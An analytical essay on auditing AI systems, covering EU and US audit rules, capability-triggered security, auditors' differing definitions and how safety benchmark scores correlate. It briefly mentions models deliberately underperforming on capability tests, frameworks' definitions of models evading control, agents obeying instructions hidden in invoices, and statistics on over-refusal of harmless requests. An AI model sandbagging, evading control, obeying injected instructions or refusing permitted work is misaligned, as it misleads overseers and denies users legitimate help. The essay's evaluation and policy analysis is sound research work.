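| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Applied in August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
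| EU code of practice for those models | Voluntary | Documented risk management and reports to the company's board |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Published safety framework, transparency reports and a yearly outside audit |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted in 2026 | None from developers; the laws provide for audit standards and a register of auditors |
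| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 | None from developers; the law orders a study of licensing for auditors |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | A documented management system, which an outside body can certify |

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These are systems used in certain sensitive areas, such as recruitment, or as safety parts of regulated products. *Article 12*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial changes and to monitor the system in use. But it lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider must decide which fields serve the purpose of the log. A provider that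 chooses badly could keep years of logs that lack the information needed to answer an important question. The article also doesn't mention protection against tampering.

The provider must also write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, in a simplified form if the firm is small. Under the European Union's amending regulation, a high-risk system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets certain conditions in that law. Evidence from one assessment can therefore satisfy a requirement in another.

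Some systems will not have to meet the high-risk duties even after those duties take effect. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the duties, as long as the design stays the same. An auditor may therefore need records of design changes to find out which rules apply. The purchasing agent would probably never be subject to the high-risk duties, because paying suppliers isn't one of the listed uses.

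Providers of general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the agent, have separate duties. If they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use, they don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable and widely used ones. For other open models, an auditor may therefore have the weights but no legal right to expect the documents that a closed developer must keep.

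Following the EU's code of practice is weaker evidence of compliance than following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities treat it as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. Companies can cite the code to help show compliance, but they don't get this presumption by following it. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and the Commission hadn't requested any for general-purpose models.

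The EU's AI Office can look beyond what companies choose to submit. For AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and for those in very large online platforms, the amended Act lets it order access to the system, require the company to keep records, inspect premises, copy data and appoint outside auditors. A company can be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. An order to keep records can stop a company from deleting evidence, but it can't recover what the company never recorded.

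California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure and doesn't require an outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes companies designing their own safety practices and disclosing the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty. The framework therefore becomes the standard for any audit, and a company with a vague one has less to violate.

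Of the three states with new audit laws, only Illinois requires developers to get an audit. Its law also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. California has told a state agency to convene groups that will set standards for auditors, and banned unregistered people from offering AI audits. Virginia's legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for risks and how it reviews them. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against that standard. A certificate is evidence that the organisation has a working process for managing its AI systems, but it doesn't prove that the purchasing agent obeyed the payment rule in October.

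### When measured capability sets the standard

Some rules require more security for more capable systems. Developers' own policies were early examples. Gomez and colleagues describe how recent models crossed capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections under the developers' safety frameworks. The EU AI Act similarly requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

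Another example is the amended Act's ban on AI systems designed to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban also covers a system not designed for this if it lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes. An auditor has to find out what the system can do before deciding whether it needs the safeguards. If weak tests fail to produce such images, the auditor may never examine the safeguards.

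In the notation used earlier, a system passes when its security score b is at least r(a), the security that the rule requires at capability a. But the auditor knows only the measured capability, m. If m is too low, the auditor applies r(m) instead of r(a), and the system wrongly passes whenever

r(m) ≤ b < r(a)

Suppose a developer's policy requires level 2 security for models that score below 50% on a hacking test and level 3 for the rest. Its testers record a score of 42%, and the developer installs level 2 security. An auditor confirms that the controls ran all year and stopped every test attack that level 2 is meant to stop. Another team then gives the model better tools, and it scores 55%. The records were authentic and complete, and the auditor reasoned correctly from them, but the model needed level 3 security.

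The compliance records may not show this error, because it happened before anyone chose which records to keep. Building tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know "remains notoriously difficult", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

A safety margin helps with random error. Suppose measured scores vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the auditor knows nothing else about the model. A model that scores 46% then has about a 21% chance of having a true score above 50%. If the policy required level 3 at 42% and above, models just below that line would have only about a 5% chance. But poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance both lower scores, possibly by much more than 5 points, so a margin based on random variation may be far too small.

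Regulators can avoid some of this by using a trigger that is easier to verify. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. An auditor can check the number of calculations against computing records without running a capability test. But the number is a rough guide to what a model can do, because training methods improve and better tools can make an existing model more capable with few additional training calculations.

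Gomez and colleagues recommend that internal auditors examine the capability tests, including whether the testers used rigorous elicitation, and check that the deployed weights match the tested ones. Their sample risk register lists failure to identify a dangerous capability as a separate risk. Developers can also apply the stricter standard before they know whether a model requires it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

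## Shared definitions: must the auditors agree on terms first?

When a rule ties the required security to measured capability, the people who measure capability and the people who test security have to mean the same thing by "the model". Auditors who never see each other's results may therefore still depend on each other for their vocabulary. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. A finding states that a particular object meets a particular standard under particular conditions.
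2. Findings on openness, capability, runtime security and compliance use some of the same terms, such as "the system", "harm", "incident" and "material change".
3. If two auditors give one of these terms different meanings, both findings can be true and still not combine.

If all three hold, nobody can put separate findings together until the auditors agree on their terms.

### Two true findings that don't combine

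Suppose the manufacturing company puts a filter in front of its purchasing agent, which holds back suspicious invoices for staff to check. The company requires the agent to process at least 90% of genuine invoices correctly without help, and to obey no more than 5% of hostile ones. These are invented test results:

| Configuration | Genuine invoices processed correctly | Hostile invoices obeyed |
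|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 960 of 1,000 (96%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| With the filter | 820 of 1,000 (82%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |

The capability auditor takes "the agent" to mean the model and its instructions, tests it without the filter and reports a pass at 96%. The security auditor counts the filter as part of the agent and reports a pass at 2%. Both reports are correct, but a manager who reads them together will wrongly conclude that the agent meets both requirements. It fails the security requirement without the filter and the capability requirement with it.

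The auditors have established that the unfiltered configuration meets the accuracy requirement and that the filtered one meets the security requirement. The manager wants a single configuration that meets both, but these findings don't show that one exists.

The auditors could have avoided this without agreeing on anything in advance. If the capability auditor had written "tested without the filter", the manager would have seen the mismatch. The manager could then have estimated the agent's accuracy with the filter by learning how many genuine invoices the filter holds back, which is 150 of the 1,000. Without the filter, the agent gets 960 right and 40 wrong. If it would have read all 150 correctly, 810 correct ones remain. If the 150 include all 40 that it would have misread, 850 remain. Its accuracy with the filter is therefore between 81% and 85%, which is too low either way.

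The argument therefore shows only that auditors must state their terms precisely enough for someone to translate one finding into the terms of the other, not that they must agree on terms beforehand. Agreeing beforehand is still usually the easiest way to make this possible, because translation works only if somebody kept the right figures. If nobody had counted the genuine invoices that the filter held back, the company would have had to run the test again.

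### Whether a model can be safe by itself

People who disagree about what a finding describes often disagree about whether it can describe a model at all. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking only at the model. One of their examples is phishing, in which an attacker emails someone a link to a malicious page. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the harmful part is the linked page, which the model is not given when it writes the email. Preventing the model from writing phishing emails would therefore require making it refuse to write any emails.

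Narayanan and Kapoor mainly have misuse in mind, and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They also accept that some content is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally made a similar exception for sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that the model can't detect whether the person consented. An auditor checking a system against the EU's ban on such images has the same problem, because testing the model can't establish consent.

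Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to build a safeguard into the model and sometimes into the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because O'Keefe's is about where to put a safeguard, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is mostly about where to look when judging safety. Moonshot had good reason to remove hacking material from Kimi's training, since a developer that publishes its weights can't rely on a filter, but removing it did not justify calling the model safe.

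Models have become much more capable since 2024, and some can now carry out an attack themselves instead of only writing text for an attacker. Carrying out the attack gives the model more context, but often doesn't reveal the most important fact, whether the owner gave permission, because an authorized security tester and an intruder may type exactly the same commands.

Safety engineers have long tried to assess parts without knowing where they will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a car electronics standard that allows a "safety element out of context", a component that engineers analyse independently of its use. They have found this difficult. One of them advised on an electric motor that a manufacturer might fit to every wheel, to the rear axle and each front wheel, or only at the back. Covering all the possible arrangements was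 more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model has many more possible uses than a motor.

A capability finding can still have a model as its object. For example, "This model, with these tools and this budget, broke into this test network" is complete because its conditions are those of the test. A safety finding must also specify the setting in which the system is used. McDermid and colleagues describe a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. That description includes an object, a standard and conditions, as the first premise requires.

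### Measurements and verdicts

The need for a standard is more debatable. One view in engineering is that nobody can call a system safe until someone has specified what would make it unsafe. A steel rod may be rated for a certain load, temperature range and length of use, and it fails if it bends too far within those limits. A general-purpose language model has no comparable list of things it must and must not do. Testers can look for known faults, but saying that the model passed means nothing if no result would count as a failure.

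One objection is that a rod that breaks at 12 kilonewtons will do so whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. But whether the rod is strong enough depends on the load. It would do for a car part that has to bear 5 kilonewtons, but not for one that has to bear 15. A written standard can also be wrong. If it required only 3 kilonewtons, it could pass a rod too weak for either part.

The objection is right about measurements but not about verdicts. "The agent read 190 of 200 invoices correctly" is a finding, even though it includes no pass mark. The first premise is therefore too broad, since it describes an audit's verdict better than an evaluation's result. To share a measurement, auditors only have to agree on what they measured, including what counts as reading an invoice correctly.

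Auditors can start work before they have settled every standard, but only if their measurements cover the conditions the eventual standard specifies. For example, engineers who have tested a rod only at room temperature can't say whether it meets a standard for use at −40°C.

### The words that findings share

The four terms in the second premise could each have at least two reasonable meanings in an audit of the purchasing agent:

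| Term | Narrow meaning | Wide meaning | What the choice affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | The model and its instructions | Also the filter and the payment check | Accuracy and attack success rates |
| Harm | Money lost | Also private data disclosed | Which attacks count as successful |
| Incident | A payment that broke the rules | Also an attempt that a control blocked | How many incidents the company reports |
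| Material change | A new permission or tool | Also a new version of the model | When an old finding expires |

Suppose a capability auditor and a security auditor both report in March, and the developer replaces the model in June. The capability auditor counts a new model version as a material change and withdraws its finding. The security auditor counts only new permissions and tools as material changes, so its finding stays in force. In September the company can still show customers a valid security report based entirely on attacks against a model it no longer uses.

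Assessing openness depends less on these terms. An assessor can establish that a developer has published a model's weights under a particular licence without deciding what counts as harm or an incident, but must still say which version of the model the licence covers. The second premise is therefore strong for capability, runtime security and compliance, but weak for openness.

Real documents contain the same ambiguities. Google DeepMind's early safety framework included a protection level at which a developer would keep the number of incidents below a set limit. McDermid and colleagues point out that for harms as severe as those in the framework, any number above zero seems highly undesirable. They suggest counting an incident whenever a safeguard is triggered, because several safeguards would have to fail before anyone came to harm. A company using that definition could report 20 incidents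 in a year when nobody was harmed, although it would report none under the everyday meaning.

When McDermid and colleagues compared the developers' frameworks, the categories also differed. Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold applied to models that could fully automate an attack. OpenAI's category covered any use of a model to disrupt the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems. A model that did half the work for a skilled attacker would fall under OpenAI's category but below Google DeepMind's threshold. Google DeepMind used "autonomy" to mean a model acquiring resources to run more copies of itself, while OpenAI used it to mean a model helping malicious users to evade control or, ultimately, evading control itself.

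Laws don't always give auditors a shared definition. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations is above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk but below the level at which California's SB 53 applies. An auditor could correctly report that its developer has no frontier model under Californian law, and a European reader could easily misunderstand the report. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor thought policymakers had settled rather arbitrarily on 10²⁶, the figure California uses.

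Officials still have to decide what a law covers after it takes effect. In their guide to putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues say the questions facing California include which companies such policies should cover and how to triage information about AI incidents.

### From a broad concept to a score

Auditors need more than a shared word, because getting from a broad concept to a number takes four steps. At first they have only the concept, which different people understand differently. Everyone at the manufacturing company wants the purchasing agent to do no harm, but the finance director is thinking of lost money and the lawyer of leaked data. The field has a similar problem, as *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety.

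Next, someone has to turn the concept into an explicit definition, for example "any payment or disclosure of supplier data that the company's rules forbid". The testers then build a test to match the definition, such as 200 hostile invoices and a program that counts forbidden payments and emails. They run the test and get a score, perhaps 4 out of 200, which they should then check against the earlier steps. If the agent can also disclose data through a web form that the program doesn't monitor, the score will be too low even though the definition was good.

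Two auditors can reach different results because they define a term differently or because they test for it differently, and the solution depends on which. If one counts leaked data as harm and the other doesn't, testing another 10,000 invoices won't reconcile their results. They have to agree on a definition or report both results. If they share a definition but have built different tests, they can run both tests on the same agent and see which failures each one misses. Published benchmarks for the same concept can give different results for either reason, and you can seldom tell which from their names.

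### Hiring an auditor that nobody has defined

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation.

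Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers usually reserve that term for systems far beyond human ability, but in federal usage it now also covers ordinary AI systems, such as an agent that reads invoices.

Under the accord quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The "or" means a company could meet the commitment with a single test score, which is an evaluation but not an audit. The company also decides what its controls are intended to do, so if it designs a filter to stop half of all attacks and the filter stops half, the control is operating as intended.

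Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in *Fortune*, that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped to design the controls, or agree a scope that leaves out the major risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would probably benefit if companies had to hire accredited assessors. This is a reason for caution about the proposed remedy, which includes minimum qualifications for assessors and independent quality review, but it doesn't weaken the criticism, because anyone can check that against the text of the accord.

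Stan reports that the companies agreed in December that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check against, and there is no deadline for them to finish. An auditor who starts early could help write better standards, but would then be checking its own work, the conflict of interest that Desai describes.

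Suppose one company hires security testers, who try to break into its systems, and another hires an accounting firm, which checks whether staff signed the right forms. Both companies have met the deadline, but the testers assessed runtime security and the accounting firm assessed compliance evidence. A customer who knows only that both companies "have an external auditor" can't compare them on either property.

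### One yardstick for capability

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards, and OpenAI has proposed one for capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, connected the proposal to the accord's clause on standards in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

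A language model reads text as a series of word fragments, or tokens, and gives each possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N)(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that was certain of every token and always right would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Testers measure the loss after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, and before the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems.

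The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens rose from about 37% to 47%.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. This requires a measure of capability, based partly on loss, that means the same thing at every company.

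Loss is attractive for this purpose because testers don't have to choose tasks, grade answers or find the best prompt. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also says that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

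The figures are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own unpublished code, so a model might score better at one company because that company's code is more repetitive. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Two models with a total loss of 300 on the same passage have predicted it equally well, but a model that divides the passage into 300 tokens has an average loss of 1.0, while one that divides it into 250 has an average of 1.2. A loss of 0.80 at OpenAI and 0.80 at Anthropic would both be true but impossible to combine, like the two reports on the purchasing agent.

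Developers could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters and testing every model on the same text. Someone would have to keep that text out of every company's training data, and an outsider seems well suited to the job. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays on limits include no outside checks, while Kaplan's post raises the possibility of embedding evaluators in the companies.

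Even if auditors measured loss on the same text, it would still leave out everything a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5. A limit based on loss alone would treat the two models the same.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates this gap for models with public weights. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. On this estimate, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a cap gave their developers a reason to put all their effort into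 later training. Kaplan warns that they would do that, and that it might be more dangerous.

A given drop in loss is also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but doesn't track it exactly. Drops from 0.99 to 0.90 and from 0.85 to 0.76 are the same size, but they may bring very different gains in ability. To set a limit just before a dangerous skill appears, a regulator would need to know the loss at which that happens.

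Loss is useful for tracking one developer's pretraining over time, which doesn't require figures that are comparable across companies. A common limit would require deciding whether two companies have reached the same level of capability, and the evidence doesn't support using loss alone for that.

### The cost of agreeing too early

If governments had made loss the official measure of capability in 2023, OpenAI's figures would have shown them very little change over almost three years. Mowshowitz observes that the company's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all of the progress came from later training and from teaching models to reason.

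Singer and colleagues describe the general problem as an evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too soon may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may expose society to serious risks. SB 53 is an attempt to escape the dilemma by having companies produce evidence that can inform later rules. But it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so a poor definition could spread before anyone knows whether it works.

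Using different definitions can also reveal problems. If ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS had both followed the same official definition of fairness, readers would have seen two matching reports and no sign of a problem. Standards also cost money to meet, and Desai, who favours them, warns that assessments must not become too expensive for smaller developers.

These objections apply much more strongly to shared pass marks and measures of capability than to shared ways of describing what an auditor tested. A pass mark gives developers a target and can distort what they build, as Kaplan fears a limit on loss would. Recording the model's version, the date and whether the filter was on distorts very little, and later auditors can add more details if these aren't enough.

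The auditors of the purchasing agent should therefore agree on which system they are testing before they start, but they can leave the meaning of "harm" open if they record what happened in each failure. Suppose two of the four successful hostile invoices made the agent disclose a supplier's address, one made it pay 40 euros and one made it pay 4,800. A reader who counts only lost money would get a harm rate of 1% from this test, while one who also counts leaked data would get 2%.

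## Do scores for different safety properties move together?

In 2026, several groups of researchers compared safety scores across dozens of models. Their results mostly suggest that auditors can't save work by running one test and inferring the results of the others. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests may not resist hidden instructions or tell the truth. The researchers also found that scores can agree or disagree because of how a test is marked.

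### How to compare two sets of scores

Rank correlation measures whether two tests put the same models in the same order. For each model, the researcher takes the difference d between its ranks on the two tests, and calculates

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and there are no ties. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five models come first to fifth on one test, and on another the top two swap places and so do the bottom two. Then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Only the order counts, so ρ can be 1 even if every model passes one test and fails the other.

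Factor analysis starts from the correlations between many tests and looks for a few hidden quantities that could produce them. Suppose pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry, and those who do well in French also do well in German, but marks in mathematics and languages are hardly related. Two factors then describe the four exams almost as well as four separate marks. The share of variance explained is the proportion of the variation in pupils' marks that the factors reproduce. The researcher chooses names for the factors, such as "mathematics" and "languages", and the calculation is no test of whether those names are right.

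A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different things. For example, two bathroom scales should rank a group of people in nearly the same order. Ranking them by height with a tape measure should give a partly similar order, because taller people tend to be heavier, but the match should be weaker than between the two scales. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that researchers measure several traits by several methods, which also shows whether tests agree only because they share a method.

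### When a safety score follows capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calculated the rank correlation between models' general capability and their scores on each of several safety benchmarks. To measure capability, it used the first principal component of the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which is the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. This component explained 70.8% of the variance in capability benchmark scores among 26 chat models, and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

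Two of the benchmarks measured alignment with human preferences. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and in Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Their correlations with the combined capability score were 0.787 and 0.621, while the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. This comparison slightly overstates how closely the two alignment benchmarks track capability, because a combined score contains less random noise than a single benchmark and so tends to correlate more strongly with other measures.

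Ren and colleagues called the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". For example, a developer could train a larger model, see its MT-Bench score rise, and advertise a safer product without doing any safety work. The researchers also warned that a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good, since a test that assigned random scores would have a correlation close to zero and measure nothing.

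The models in that study, such as Llama 2, are long out of date, so its exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful, and later researchers have applied similar methods to far more benchmarks.

### Tests with the same label

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept their creators said they measured, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They left out four benchmarks that barely separated the best models from the middling ones, and four on which the answer format had distorted the rankings.

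On the remaining 48, capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between tests with the same label were close to zero or negative. An auditor who picked one bias test could therefore favour a model that another bias test would rank near the bottom.

The capability benchmarks were weak in a different way, because scores on reasoning tests correlated about as strongly with scores on knowledge tests as with each other. They therefore had convergent validity but little discriminant validity.

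Desai and colleagues then examined whether two benchmarks correlate more strongly when they share a concept or when they share a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that a program matches against a key, and free answers that a language model grades. Sharing a format was about twice as strong a predictor of correlation (coefficient 0.275) as sharing a concept (0.138). This analysis covered only benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, so the ratio may differ for other concepts.

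Some benchmarks may be mislabeled. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The correlation of BBQ's accuracy score with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. This score is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a commercial model.

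Each benchmark has its own prompts and scoring method, so comparing benchmarks can't fully separate the effects of the two. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated them by testing all 25 combinations of the prompts and scoring methods from five safety benchmarks on 13 open models. They had each model answer each prompt once and applied all five scoring methods to the same answers.

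Changing the scoring method shifted the estimated share of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts did, with median standard deviations of 0.155 and 0.099. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this difference suggestive, since scoring had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models. But in some cases the scoring method made a large difference. Under the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scoring method, 97% of answers counted as unsafe, compared with only about 12% of answers to the same prompts under JailbreakBench's method, which requires specific harmful details.

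They also checked convergent and discriminant validity for ten kinds of harm. If each benchmark measures the harm it is named for, the middle column below should have the higher figure.

| Kind of harm | Correlation for the same harm on different benchmarks | Correlation with other harms on the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

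The middle figure was higher for only four of the ten kinds, and never by much. A model's privacy rank depended far more on the choice of benchmark than on how the model handled privacy, so a privacy ranking in an audit report means little without the name of the benchmark.

The benchmarks ranked extreme cases more consistently. Google's Gemma 2 was among the three safest models in every combination in the ranking comparison, while a model retrained for finance moved by as many as nine places. An auditor can therefore rely on these tests more for identifying the worst models than for choosing between two average ones.

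Grading doesn't hide every difference between models, either. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured what affected the scores from an automated auditing tool. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size was 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the model that asked the questions, and 0.25 for the model that graded the answers.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

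Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used factor analysis to find out what eight safety benchmarks have in common. They had complete results for 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two together explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | A language model grades them |
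| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A program measures similarity to reference answers; a classifier sorts them |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A program searches for set phrases |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the factor names only summarise which benchmarks go together, and that their data don't clearly show whether there are two factors or three. The three groups also match the scoring methods in the last column, so part of the separation may come from how the benchmarks are scored, as the results of Desai and colleagues would suggest. Oddly, Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench fall outside the refusal factor, although both test whether models refuse harmful requests.

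The negative correlations within the first group are harder to attribute to differences in grading, since language models grade all four of its benchmarks. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores well by answering them. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore tend to refuse harmless ones more often too. Desai and colleagues also found that refusal and over-refusal scores moved in opposite directions.

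An average can hide this trade-off. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard measures over-refusal. A model that refused everything would be useless, but it would score about 100% on each of the five and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of about 83% across the six.

Even refusal may not be a single property. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed how 81 AI models answered 398 HarmBench items. They built several statistical models of the answers and tested how well each predicted held-out answers. The best one with a single refusal ability had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. One with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text had an error of 0.258.

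The copyright items differed most from the rest. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric in training, which has little to do with whether it will explain how to make a weapon. But even after the researchers removed the copyright items, a statistical model with two abilities fitted the other two kinds of request slightly better than a model with one.

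*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found nearly the opposite with MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. One factor dominated, which suggests that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. Both results can be right because they come from different items and different models, so an auditor can't assume that refusal has the same structure in every test.

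### A trade-off that disappeared

All these benchmarks test how models answer questions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied benchmarks for agents, which are closer to runtime security. They ran up to 22 models on four of them:

- R-Judge shows a model records of what agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows instructions hidden in the material it reads.
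- AgentHarm tests how much of a harmful task an agent completes.
- AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but only five models completed it.

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between how well a model recognised harmless records in R-Judge and how well it did on AgentHarm. When they had results for only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off.

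They then drew random groups of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so a result like the early one often arises by chance. But a correlation of +0.02 doesn't prove that the two abilities are unrelated. Leaving out one developer at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39. With 18 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.62 or more.

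The individual results alone show that one benchmark can't replace another. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 but the worst score for recognising harmless records, clearing only 4% of them. It also resisted only 32% of the hidden instructions in its valid InjecAgent runs. AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safe if the agent tries and fails, so Llama's good score may partly reflect failed attempts rather than refusals.

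*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), an earlier comparison, found a similar lack of agreement. It ranked 12 models on four agent benchmarks and measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. The result was 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance.

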